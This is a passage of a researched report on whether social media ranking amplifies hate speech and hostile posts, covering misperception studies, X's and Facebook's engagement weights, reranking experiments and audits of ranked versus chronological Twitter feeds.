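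If seeing hate speech often desensitises people to it, surveys understate exposure most among the people who see the most. Oversensitivity would also be a weaker explanation for the survey results, because heavy users would be reporting frequent hate speech despite overlooking more of it.

### How angry a post seems

People who read political tweets tend to think the writers were angrier than the writers say they were. The psychologist William Brady and colleagues (2023) used software to find tweets about American politics, some expressing moral outrage, and messaged the people who had written them. Those who agreed to take part reported how outraged and how happy they had felt, within 15 minutes of posting. Other people later judged the writers' feelings from the tweets. According to Northwestern University's *People online might not be as outraged as you think* (2023), the readers inferred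 more outrage than the writers had reported, but judged happiness more accurately.

The team ran three of these studies, with 333 authors and 650 readers in all. Each reader judged 30 tweets (Dolan, 2023, *People systematically overperceive the level of moral outrage expressed in political tweets*). The data contained some duplicated observations, but the results held when Carriere corrected the error (2026, *A comment on "Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks"*).

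Readers' overestimates of outrage are weaker evidence of misperception than they seem, because an author may write more angrily than they feel, and readers would then have understood the tweet correctly. Brady told Dolan that such exaggeration could not fully explain the results, but that the study was not designed to separate authors' motives from readers' bias. Annotators may also tend to see extra anger, which could raise their counts. The tendency would therefore widen the gap between samples and surveys only if it were stronger in ordinary users than in trained annotators. That is plausible for people who spend a lot of time on social media learning about politics, since they overestimated outrage the most.

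A follow-up experiment is closer to the survey question because participants gave an overall impression. They looked at artificial feeds with either more outraged or more neutral political tweets, then judged how outraged the platform's users were in general. Those with the angrier feed gave much higher ratings, and based them on just a few especially outraged tweets. Carriere reproduced this result, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.09 to 2.51 for the difference between the two feeds. People who tell a survey that they "often" see hate may likewise be relying on a few vivid posts.

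In another experiment, people who had seen the angrier feed rated new outraged posts as more appropriate for the platform. That could make them less likely to call such posts hateful. All these studies measured outrage in political tweets. Such outrage overlaps with divisive content but need not involve hate speech.

### How many people seem to post it

Americans also greatly overestimate how many users post abuse. In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content* (2025), Lee, Neumann and colleagues surveyed 1,090 US adults between June 2023 and April 2024, in three samples that matched the census on age, gender, race and ethnicity. Respondents read how earlier researchers had used a classifier to find severely toxic comments on Reddit, then guessed what share of active accounts had posted at least one over 18 months. The average guess was 43%, but the earlier researchers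 had found 3.1%. The 295 people in the first sample also guessed that 47% of Facebook users had shared false news, compared with a measured 8.5%.

Respondents might have had milder comments in mind, so the second sample of 185 people took a test. They read 20 Reddit comments, half of which the classifier had scored as severely toxic, and said which ones those were. The usual measure of performance on such a task is

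d′ = z(share of toxic comments identified) − z(share of harmless comments wrongly flagged)

where z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. The average was 2.45 with almost no bias in either direction, which corresponds to getting about 89% of both kinds right. Yet the same people guessed on average that 45% of accounts had posted toxic comments, and only eight of the 185 did not overestimate. They could recognise toxic comments when told to look for them, in a set where every second comment was toxic. Spotting one in a feed of hundreds is a different skill.

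The 3.1% comes from *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (Kumar, Hancock and colleagues, 2022), which analysed English-language comments from January 2020 to June 2021. It identified 929,000 accounts with at least one comment above a strict toxicity score. These accounts wrote a third of all comments on Reddit, including 14 million toxic ones (0.8% of the total).

The strict cut-off explains some of the 13-fold overestimate. When Lee and colleagues lowered it from 0.9 to 0.5, 33% of accounts qualified, and the average guess was only about eight points too high. But the lower cut-off also catches a lot of harmless material. When the Reddit researchers hand-checked comments from accounts they had not already identified, only 19% of those that passed the 0.5 cut-off were toxic. If the same were true of the accounts added by the lower cut-off, the real share of accounts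 that posted toxic comments would be about 9%. It would be somewhat higher in practice, because an account with several flagged comments is more likely to have at least one that is toxic. Most respondents would still have guessed far too high.

Most toxic comments on Reddit came from busy users who were usually civil, rather than from a few dedicated abusers. The researchers counted toxic comments only from accounts that had posted a very toxic one, so the 3.1% of accounts that met this condition wrote all the comments counted. The typical account in this group posted six toxic comments in 18 months. Among the accounts that the researchers could sort by behaviour, 72% were occasional offenders, and they wrote 70% of the toxic comments. The worst 4% wrote only 3% of the toxic comments because they posted so little, although about 18% of what they posted was toxic.

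Hate speech may follow a different pattern. Only 14% of the toxic comments the researchers read attacked people's identity, and half of those concerned politics. Lee and colleagues cite another team that traced 60% of the hateful tweets it studied to a small right-wing community.

People can overestimate how many users post abuse without overestimating how often it appears. A user who sees ten abusive comments in a week, all from one account, may wrongly assume that ten people wrote them but still be right about how often abuse appears. Respondents to the UNESCO and Ipsos survey reported only how often they saw it, and they answered with a word rather than a percentage. People tend to guess too high when estimating the size of any small group, which accounts for some of the 43% estimate but has no obvious bearing on an answer of "often".

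The first sample guessed that accounts with toxic comments wrote 38% of everything on Reddit, close to the true figure of 33%. Lee and colleagues argue that respondents were therefore nearly right about volume. But the 33% covers all comments by those accounts, about 97% of them harmless, so the guess doesn't show whether people know how much toxic content there is. Respondents also guessed that such accounts made up 38% of users, so they seem to have assumed that these accounts post about as much as anyone else, and to have come close to the right answer by luck.

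Many users can come across abusive comments posted by a few people. Over the 18 months, 55% of Reddit accounts posted in a thread that contained a toxic comment, although Kumar and colleagues had no record of who read which comments. People who see abuse in many conversations could easily conclude that abusive users are common.

That belief also affects people's mood and some of their views of others. In the third sample, 611 people either learned the true figures or read about how Reddit began. Those who learned the figures felt more positive, were slightly less inclined to think that Americans were in moral decline, and judged more accurately how far other people share their wish for less harmful content. Their general trust in others and their cynicism didn't change. The experiment didn't test whether the correction changed how much toxic content people remembered seeing, so it can't show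 that the mistaken belief inflates survey answers.

### Reports checked against records

No published study appears to have asked people how much hate speech they have seen and then checked their feeds, which would be the direct way to settle these questions. Researchers have compared self-reports with records for simpler things, mostly time and activity. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) summarises several such comparisons. Facebook users overestimated how long they spent on the site but underestimated how many times they visited, and TikTok users also tended to overestimate their time.

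For *The Accuracy of Survey Measures on Political Activity on Facebook*, 758 Hungarian users gave researchers their Facebook data and answered survey questions about what they did there. Their answers were moderately correlated with the data. People typically underestimated their general activity and overestimated their political activity. If people remember hate speech the way they remember political activity, they overstate in surveys how often they see it, though remembering what you scrolled past is very different from remembering what you posted.

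Survey answers seem to depend partly on what is in the feed. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that changes to ranking often significantly alter how much of a given kind of content people say they have seen. It also warns that classifiers can miss what users experience as harassment. Comparing survey answers with logs would therefore require human annotators, and ideally researchers would also go back over the posts with the users, as in the German interviews.

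The main obstacle is the amount of reading. If 500 people each recorded 200 posts a day for a week, annotators would have to label 700,000 posts, more than in the whole 2026 audit, to find about 2,000 hateful ones. A classifier could narrow the search. In that audit, Tonneau and colleagues found about half of the hateful tweets among the 3.2% of tweets that the best models scored highest. At the same rate, annotators could find about 1,000 of the 2,000 hateful posts by reading 22,400. Researchers could then ask the people who had scrolled past those posts whether they remembered any.

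## Whether hostile posts draw more engagement

Whether engagement-based ranking favours hostile posts depends on how people react to them. Most of the evidence is about toxic or divisive content, and the little evidence on hate speech itself is less clear.

### Two posts scored with X's published weights

In 2023 Twitter became the first major platform to publish its ranking weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The company changes the weights often and revised them soon after the release. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, an early commentary from CSMaP at New York University, put a reply at 27 times the value of a repost. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) uses a version that gives 13.5 to a reply, 1 to a repost and 0.5 to a like.

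X published its working weights again on 13 August 2026, Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's reading of the code, a like still counted 0.5, but a reply now counted only 5.

Suppose, as in the invented example at the start, that a user has a 10% chance of liking a holiday photo and a 1% chance of replying to it, but a 4% chance of liking an insulting post about a rival party and a 4% chance of replying to it. With the 2023 weights, the photo scores 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.185. The insulting post scores 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.560, almost all of it from expected replies.

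| Weights and circumstances | Holiday photo | Insulting post |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 weights | 0.185 | 0.560 |
| August 2026 weights | 0.100 | 0.220 |
| August 2026, insulting post by an account the user doesn't follow | 0.100 | 0.165 |
| August 2026, photo by someone who follows the user and whom the user follows | 0.250 | 0.220 |
| August 2026, 0.2% chance that the user reports the insulting post | 0.100 | −0.248 |

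The third row reflects a rule that multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75. In the fourth row, the photo ranks higher because X now adds 15 to the reply weight when the author and reader follow each other.

The last row is the most relevant to hate speech. A report has a weight of −234, so even a 1 in 1,900 chance of a report would put the insulting post below the photo. But the model makes a separate prediction for each reader, so a hateful post can score low for someone likely to report it and high for someone likely to argue with it or applaud it.

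The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and X sets them partly to compensate for how rare some reactions are, so they don't mean that one reply is worth ten likes. Changing them may matter less than the example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, trained it on tweets about the 2024 US election, and compared how it ordered posts under the 2023 and 2026 weights. The rank correlation was 0.995, so the order hardly changed. They mainly studied tweets linking to unreliable websites, which are not necessarily hostile.

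### How X changed its ranking in 2026

In January 2026 X released the code for a new prediction model built on the same technology as Grok. The model learns from users' histories and no longer relies on features engineers designed by hand, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. The formula is still a weighted sum.

Qué!'s *X admite que su algoritmo roto premia el conflicto* (2026) reports that in July Nikita Bier, X's head of product, admitted that the algorithm had been prioritising conflict between strangers and promised to show posts mainly to mutual followers. Days earlier, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that the company had fixed a fault that may have filled feeds with posts from accounts users didn't follow. The bonus for mutual followers in the August weights fits Bier's promise. Companies rarely admit that their ranking favoured hostile exchanges, but many arguments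 between strangers are neither hateful nor toxic.

Elon Musk announced two more changes in October. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* described them as a move away from relying mainly on likes, reposts and replies. According to Mick's *X AI Algorithm Update*, one user's reading of the latest code, a like had a weight of 0.708 by December, and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 in August to −55.72. X can now also cancel the points for expected replies when it labels a post as fishing for them, though Mick could not confirm that this was switched on. X keeps posts it labels as insulting people out of the For You feeds of anyone who doesn't follow the author. If the labels are accurate, that could stop a lot of offensive content from reaching strangers.

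Hostile posts could also benefit from a new credit for viewing time. The 2023 formula apparently gave none, which Narayanan welcomed in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute because people can't help staring at some posts that they would never like or share. The August 2026 weights add 0.004 for each second a user is predicted to spend on a post. An extra 30 seconds would add 0.12, as much as the gap between the two posts in the second row of the table.

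### A model of the feedback loop

A ranking formula responds to users' behaviour, and users respond to the ranking. To study what happens when each keeps changing the other, Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio (2025), in *Ranking for Engagement*, built a mathematical model of a platform that ranks news items by popularity:

popularity = clicks + η × highlights

A highlight is a like, a share or some other endorsement, and η (eta) is how much more weight the platform gives it than a click. The model assumes that users click more on items near the top of the list, prefer items on their own side of an issue, and highlight only items close to their own opinion. People with extreme opinions highlight more readily than moderates.

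In a hypothetical example, 100 people see a moderate article and an extreme one. Sixty click the moderate article, and 5% of them (three people) highlight it. Forty click the extreme article, and 20% of them (eight people) highlight it. Each click earns an article one point and each highlight earns η points. If η is 0, the moderate article leads 60 to 40. If η is 10, the extreme article leads 120 to 90, and the platform moves it to the top for the next 100 readers. If the higher position shifts ten clicks from the moderate article to the extreme one, the extreme article gains 150 points in the second round and the moderate article gains 75, so the lead grows even though nobody's opinions have changed.

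Germano and colleagues predict that raising η increases engagement but makes what people read more extreme and less accurate. Platforms generally benefit most from a high η. Personalised rankings, which give more weight to the behaviour of like-minded users, increase polarisation further. The researchers propose a tax on highlights to give platforms a reason to choose a lower η.

One test of the prediction used Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In surveys from Italy and the United States, people who got political information online, particularly from Facebook, moved further towards extreme positions after the change than people who did not. They also became more hostile to the other side. But Italy held a general election in March 2018 and the United States held midterms that November. Even without the ranking change, the campaigns could have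 had more effect on people who follow politics online than on other people.

In *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) tested the feedback loop between clicks and rankings with hundreds of participants. Each participant saw a ranked list of up to ten news articles, clicked one and could highlight it, and these choices changed the list for later participants. When the platform gave highlighted clicks extra weight and personalised the lists, articles favoured by people with extreme views rose in the rankings, and less extreme readers then clicked them more often. The experiment changed both features at once, so it can't show how much either contributed. The extra weight also made a highlighted click count 101 times as much as an ordinary one. On X in December 2026, a like had only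 2.6 times the weight of a click, though copying a post's link had 73 times.

The model and the experiment concern the political position of news articles, not their hostility. An extreme article can be polite, and someone with moderate views on most issues can write a hateful comment. The model also assumes that people react to what they agree with, so it leaves out the angry replies that put the insulting post first in the X example.

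### What people react to

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by US news outlets and members of Congress in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. Posts about the other party were shared about twice as often as posts about the author's own. Each word referring to the other party or its politicians raised the odds of a share by 67%, much more than negative or moral-emotional words did. Such words also strongly predicted angry reactions on Facebook. This study comes closest to measuring divisive content, although a post can mention the other party without attacking it. Readers of a partisan outlet mostly agree with its politics, so the result fits the model's assumption that people share what they agree with.

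In a study described in Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Ziv Epstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about their personal values and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale. Users were more likely to engage with posts that conflicted with their values. Such posts need not be hostile. For example, someone who values humility might object to a cheerful post about a new sports car.

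It is less clear that angry posts draw replies in particular. In Li and Gao's election tweets, those with the angriest or most disgusted language got a slightly larger share of their engagement from reposts, and a slightly smaller share from replies, than the calmest ones. Replies went more to long tweets and to well-known authors. The fourfold difference in replies between the photo and the insulting post may therefore overstate the effect of insults, at least for political tweets. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of thought because it takes effort to write, but a reply can also be a two-word insult that takes little of either.

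A more general problem with engagement records is that users choose whom to follow. Suppose a partisan commentator publishes 80 hostile posts and 20 others, and both kinds average 50 shares because the commentator's followers enjoy both. A local reporter publishes five hostile posts and 95 others, and both kinds average ten shares. Hostility makes no difference for either author, but when a researcher pools the 200 posts, the hostile ones average 48 shares and the others 17.

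This confound matters for judging whether an author gains by becoming more hostile, or whether a platform would lose engagement by hiding hostile posts. In the example, the commentator's followers would readily share something else. The confound matters less for what a ranked feed shows, because a model can predict reactions without identifying their cause. It would promote the commentator's posts, most of which are hostile.

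The platform's ranking is a second confound. A post that the algorithm shows to more people will usually collect more likes, so engagement counts from ranked feeds partly measure how widely the algorithm showed each post. Reactions per view would be a better measure, but outsiders often lack the view counts.

*Hatemongers ride on echo chambers to escalate hate speech diffusion* (Goel, Sahnan and colleagues, 2023) used classifiers to identify hate speech among more than 32 million posts on Twitter, Reddit and Gab (a network with almost no moderation), and measured the cascade of reshares or comments that followed a post. The size of a cascade did not differ significantly between hateful and other posts on Twitter and Gab, but there was a weak difference on Reddit.

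Who wrote a post mattered more to its spread than whether it was hateful. Users with at least five hateful posts started 56% of the Twitter cascades with a volume above 50, more than 70% of those on Reddit and 88% of those on Gab. On Twitter and Gab, these users' harmless posts were more likely to produce large cascades than their hateful ones.

Goel and colleagues found that users' hatefulness was almost unrelated to their follower counts, so large followings don't seem to explain the result, but the number of posts users write might. Users who post more are more likely to reach the five-post threshold, even if some of their posts are wrongly flagged. If the classifier had a false-positive rate of 1%, a harmless user who wrote 500 posts would get five flags on average. Prolific users are also likely to start more large cascades because they start more cascades overall.

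The evidence that people share political hostility is fairly good, but the evidence that they share hate speech more than other posts is weak.

### What Facebook's documents said about comments and anger

The documents that Frances Haugen copied include the weights behind Facebook's 2018 change, which the company called "meaningful social interactions". The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021 that Facebook gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a plain reshare, and 30 for a substantial comment. Germano and colleagues note that reactions from people outside a user's friends counted 0.3 to 0.5 times as much. With the basic weights, the holiday photo would score 0.40 and the insulting post 1.24.

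Facebook's researchers warned that the change was having unhealthy effects on politics and news. Political parties in Europe had told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now did better. One party in Poland estimated that its negative posts had risen from half of its output to 80%. This estimate, though self-reported, suggests that the ranking changed what people wrote as well as what they saw.

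The Washington Post reported in October 2021, citing internal company documents, that Facebook began in 2017 to give every emoji reaction, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when ranking posts. In 2019 its data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. The company cut the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. According to the documents, users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

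A spokeswoman told the Post that Facebook tries to reduce the distribution of content that creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions. The company told the Journal that a ranking change had not caused the world's divisions, since partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but the researchers' warnings were about whether the ranking weights rewarded angry posts, and Facebook's decision to stop counting angry reactions supports them on that point.

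Dropping the anger weight may have contributed to the fall in Facebook's hate speech rate over the following year. Facebook was changing its detection and other parts of its ranking at the same time, so nobody outside the company can say how much this change contributed.

### Experiments that hid or moved hostile posts

Researchers can avoid the problem of self-chosen audiences by hiding hostile posts from randomly chosen users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did this in their six-week browser extension experiment in 2022. Participants whose extension hid toxic text spent about 9% less time a day on Facebook than the control group, and saw and clicked on fewer adverts there, as one of the researchers explains in ProMarket, a site run by a University of Chicago research centre.

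The effect across all three platforms was smaller. An index combining time, posts viewed, reactions, advert clicks and other measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, enough to move a typical user from the 50th percentile of engagement to about the 48th. The drop was largest on Facebook, smaller on Twitter and smallest on YouTube. The overall drop was small even though the extension reduced average toxicity a lot, by about the difference between a typical user's feed and one of the least toxic 2% of feeds. Part of the drop may have come from users having less to read, since the extension removed content without replacing it.

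Participants shifted some of the lost time to other sites, such as Reddit. Their own posts also became less toxic, although the extension never hid these.

The experiment also tested part of the feedback loop, namely whether the platforms' algorithms select fewer toxic posts for users who stop reacting to them. Participants could no longer react to the toxic posts that the extension hid, but the algorithms kept selecting as much toxic content for them as for the control group. Six weeks may have been too short, or the algorithms' predictions may depend more on older behaviour and on similar users than on one person's recent reactions.

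In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. Participants also said how much they would have to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. Some toxic posts raised the amount they asked for, which suggests that people can be curious about posts they would rather not have seen.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) tested an extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 users for ten days during the 2024 US election campaign. The extension used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or anti-democratic attitudes, then moved them up or down the feed without hiding them. Moving them down made people feel about two degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, and moving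 them up had the opposite effect. Many of these divisive posts would not count as hate speech.

In the largest experiment of this kind, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*) assigned 9,386 US users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternative rankings from September 2024 to February 2025. Only one of the five deliberately demoted hostile posts. It moved up posts that scored well for qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and moved down posts that scored highly for qualities such as insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. The other four promoted constructive posts, added news, or replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes or would appeal to both parties.

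| Platform | Change in active time a day, all five rankings combined |
|---|---|
| Facebook | 22 seconds less |
| Reddit | 12 seconds less |
| X | 19 seconds more |

Participants whose feeds demoted hostile posts also spent less time on Facebook and Reddit and more on X. Across all five rankings, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other party narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the groups that saw added news or posts challenging stereotypes. The group that saw fewer hostile posts reported no significant decline.

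The result for X is hard to reconcile with the idea that its ranking already maximised the time people spent there. But it doesn't isolate the effect of demoting hostile posts, because a similar ranking that only promoted constructive posts had effects that Stray and colleagues couldn't distinguish statistically from those of the ranking that also demoted hostile ones. The extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones. And because only a few thousand users had the new rankings, people had no reason to change what they posted.

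### How strong the commercial incentive is

A 9% fall in time on Facebook, with fewer adverts seen, would be a serious loss for a company that depends on advertising. If the estimate is right, Facebook had a financial incentive in 2022 not to hide all toxic content. The later experiment suggests a weaker incentive, since people spent only seconds less on Facebook and Reddit and more time on X. That experiment mostly moved or replaced posts, which is closer to what a platform would do than leaving gaps in the feed.

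The incentive to keep hate speech must be much smaller, because there is so little of it. The extension hid about 7% of what users would have seen, while hate speech made up 0.29% of tweets in the audit. If time spent fell in proportion to the amount hidden, removing only hate speech at that rate would reduce it by about 0.4%. At Facebook's published rate of 0.02% of views, the reduction would be under 0.03%. Hateful posts might hold people's attention better than ordinary rudeness, but even if each one were ten times as engaging, the reduction on Facebook would be under 0.3%.

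X sorts posts by whether they are safe for advertisers' brands and places adverts only beside suitable ones, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. A hateful post may therefore bring in less advertising revenue than a harmless one that keeps someone scrolling just as long, a difference that measures of engagement leave out.

When the extension hid toxic posts on three platforms, users shifted some of the time they had spent there to rivals, so a company that hides such posts alone may lose users to its competitors. If all the companies hid them, each would probably lose less.

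A company can therefore promote hostile posts without wanting them. People use platforms considerably less without personalised ranking, so companies have a much stronger reason to keep it than to keep hostile posts. But a formula that ranks posts by predicted reactions will promote hostile ones wherever people react to them. Filtering them out takes deliberate work, such as building accurate classifiers in dozens of languages, and the company has to pay for that work whether or not users would miss the posts.

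## Audits that compare real users' ranked and chronological feeds

Engagement records show what people react to, but not which posts a platform then puts in their feeds. To measure this, researchers collect a ranked feed and a chronological feed for the same person at the same moment. The person follows the same accounts in both cases, so the difference between the feeds comes from the algorithm.

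Milli and colleagues ran such an audit on Twitter from 11 to 27 February 2023. They recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets of their ranked feed while an overlay hid the page. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to fetch the ten newest tweets from accounts each user followed. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both feeds. Participants then rated the tweets from both feeds in a single random order. More than half of the participants took part more than once, so the study collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

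For every tweet, participants judged how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author was. They also placed political tweets on a scale from far left to far right. If a tweet leaned left, they said whether it expressed "anger, frustration, or hostility" towards a person or group on the right, and vice versa. The audit therefore measured divisive content only when it was aimed at a political camp.

A French team measured toxic content instead. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) studied 463 volunteers who had heard about the project through newspapers, radio or Twitter adverts. An extension recorded the tweets shown on their desktop screens, and a classifier flagged those with insults, threats or obscenities. The team compared these tweets with everything that a large sample of the accounts the volunteers followed had published over the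 same weeks, rather than with a chronological feed from one moment.

### How much more hostility the ranked feeds contained

Both audits found more hostility in the ranked feeds. The first four rows of the table come from the American audit and the last from the French one.

| What the audit counted | Without ranking | With ranking | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets with animosity towards the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 1.4 |
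| The same, as a share of political tweets | 37% | 44% | 1.2 |
| Tweets whose author seemed at least slightly angry | 18% | 26% | 1.4 |
| The same, as a share of political tweets | 52% | 62% | 1.2 |
| Toxic tweets by followed accounts | 2.2% | about 3.3% | 1.5 |

In their main results, Milli and colleagues report that ranking raised the anger expressed by tweets' authors by 0.47 standard deviations and animosity by 0.24. The standard deviation here measures how much chronological feeds differ between users. For animosity it is about 13 percentage points, so an increase of 0.24 standard deviations means the share of divisive tweets rose from 8.5% to 11.6%, or about three more in every hundred. The accounts people follow therefore seem to matter more than ranking does, although some of the 13-point variation is due to chance because each feed had only ten tweets.

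Ranking also raised sadness and anxiety, by 0.22 and 0.23 standard deviations, but hardly changed happiness. Participants felt angrier after reading the ranked tweets and thought worse of the other political side. The results were similar when OpenAI's language model GPT-4 labeled the tweets, so participants' own political biases are unlikely to explain the findings.

Ranking increased animosity more for left-leaning users, from 34% to 43% of the political tweets in their feeds, than for right-leaning users, from 45% to 48%. It also doubled the share of political tweets shown to left-leaning users that leaned right, from 8% to 16%, while the share shown to right-leaning users that leaned left stayed at 21%. Only 188 participants leaned right, so the figures for them are less precise. If people are quicker to call a post hateful when it attacks their own side, the overall figures may understate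 how much ranking increased what left-leaning users would call hate.

Some of the increase in anger probably comes from the ranked feeds showing fewer news posts. News outlets post constantly, so they fill a newest-first feed. Reuters and the New York Times were the most common accounts in the chronological feeds, and both appeared far less often in the ranked ones. Tweets averaged 0.40 links in the chronological feeds and 0.11 in the ranked ones. Headlines tend to be calmer than personal comments, so a feed that only limited how often each account could appear might also look angrier than a chronological one. *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* found that the ranked feed showed people less news, but from less extreme sources.

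The timing of the American audit was also unusual. Elon Musk wrote about 8% of the tweets in the ranked feeds, compared with under 1% in the chronological ones, and no other account gained nearly as much. The newsletter Platformer reported that month that Twitter had deployed code to boost his tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was right, some of the difference between the feeds came from that boost rather than from predictions of what users would react to.

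The French audit measured reactions per view, which most engagement studies do not. Toxic tweets got more than twice as many likes and replies per view as other tweets, but 10–20% fewer retweets and quotes. A formula that rewards predicted likes and replies would therefore tend to favour toxic tweets, as the ranked feeds did. The estimated amplification was 49%, with a margin of error from 38% to 61%. For an earlier period, December 2022 to January 2023, the estimate was 32%, based on only 101 participants.

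Tweets with the highest reply rates, above 1.67% of views, were almost absent from the ranked feeds, which doesn't fit this explanation as neatly. Bouchaud and colleagues suggest that Twitter stops recommending popular tweets to make room for new ones. The causation may also run the other way. A tweet that only the author's friends see may get many replies per view, and showing it to thousands of strangers may lower that rate.

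Amplification varied a lot between the French participants, and for some the toxic share more than doubled. But amplification did not correlate significantly with how toxic the accounts they followed were. If ranking multiplies everyone's exposure by roughly the same factor, the increase is largest for people who already follow hostile accounts. Amplification of 1.5 adds one toxic tweet in every 200 for a user whose followed accounts post 1% toxic tweets, and six for a user whose followed accounts post 6%.

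### Abusive content in Twitter's own data

*Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter* (Bandy and Lazovich, 2023), the study that comes closest to measuring hate speech, found a small effect in the opposite direction. It used a month of the company's view records, from November 2021, to measure "marginally abusive" content, such as insults and targeted cursing, that doesn't break Twitter's rules. Most of this would be offensive content. Hate speech that the company recognised would not count, because it breaks the rules, but an insult to a religious group that fell just short of violating the policy presumably would.

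Marginally abusive tweets made up a slightly smaller share of views for users with ranked feeds than for users with chronological feeds. But users with ranked feeds viewed more tweets in total, so they saw more marginally abusive tweets overall. Suppose a user with a chronological feed views 100 tweets a day, 5% of them abusive, and a user with a ranked feed views 130, 4.5% of them abusive. The first user sees 5 abusive tweets a day and the second sees 5.85. At these rates, the user with the ranked feed sees more abusive tweets if they view over about 11% more tweets in total.

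This comparison used a different group of users for each feed, rather than comparing two feeds for the same person. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025) describes it as a randomised experiment, so differences between the groups shouldn't affect the result much.

Some people in the ranked group may have switched their feeds to newest-first order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes another internal experiment that withheld ranking from a control group, and people in its ranked group could make this switch in the phone apps. If some of Bandy and Lazovich's ranked users did the same, the true effects of ranking would be somewhat larger than the measured ones.

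Twitter's filters could explain the lower rate. According to *A Keyword Based Approach to Understanding the Overpenalization of Marginalized Groups* (2022), the company used a model to score English tweets for marginal abuse and did not recommend tweets that scored above a threshold to people who didn't follow their authors. The same system could therefore have promoted rude tweets from followed accounts while filtering out the rudest tweets from strangers.

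That would help reconcile this result with the French one, which covered only tweets by followed accounts. Strangers' tweets made up about 37% of the French participants' feeds. If the tweets by followed accounts were 3.3% toxic, the whole feed could match the unranked rate of 2.2% only if about 0.4% of the strangers' tweets were toxic. This would take a very good filter, so other differences probably matter too. The two teams measured slightly different things in different populations, and Musk bought the company between the studies.

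Bandy and Lazovich also found that exposure varied significantly between users, and that more active users had a higher rate as well as a higher total. For example, if a light user views 50 tweets a day and 2% are abusive, while a heavy user views 500 and 4% are, the light user sees one abusive tweet a day and the heavy user sees 20. If hate speech follows the same pattern, applying one average rate to everyone underestimates heavy users' exposure and overestimates light users'. The researchers did not find out why the rate rises with activity, but active users may follow more combative accounts or read further into arguments.

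### Whether people wanted these posts

A ranked feed might contain more hostile posts because users like them. Milli and colleagues tested this by asking participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see others like it. Participants said yes for 65% of all tweets in the ranked feeds and 63% in the chronological feeds. But they valued the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. They did not want 22% of the political tweets in the ranked feeds, compared with 16% in the chronological feeds.

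Twitter's internal tests found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. A feed can therefore keep people on the platform longer while showing them political tweets they say they would rather not see. This mismatch is modest, though, since participants still wanted 56% of the political tweets in their ranked feeds.

The researchers then used these answers to build a third feed for each participant. They pooled the tweets from both feeds, about 18 after removing duplicates, and scored each one 1 if the participant wanted tweets like it, 0 if the participant was indifferent and −1 if the participant did not want them. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. It had fewer angry, partisan and hostile tweets than the ranked feed, and more happy ones.

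But almost all of the drop in animosity came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before, and the feed had fewer tweets by the other side overall. For example, a Democrat's feed would lose tweets that insult Democrats but keep those that insult Republicans. If platforms ranked posts this way, people might report seeing less hate while their feeds still contained plenty of hostility towards others.

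This side effect may depend on the small pool of tweets. Participants wanted nearly two thirds of them, so on average they had about 11 to fill ten places. The method mostly removed unwanted tweets and had little room to choose among the rest. A platform could choose from many more, including polite posts from the other side. The team also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without animosity, which greatly reduced hostility without showing people more of their own side.

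*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared X users' feeds with their general values rather than with their opinions of particular posts. The researchers collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American participants in September and October 2024, using quotas for ethnicity, gender and party that made the sample resemble the US population. They surveyed participants on 19 values, such as tradition, caring and achievement, and used a language model to score each post for the same values. They then examined which posts by followed accounts the algorithm was more likely to place in the For You feed.

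They measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists put the 19 values in the same order and −1 if the orders are opposite. The posts of followed accounts matched users' values moderately well, with a correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own, so the algorithm tended to pick posts that fitted users' values less well.

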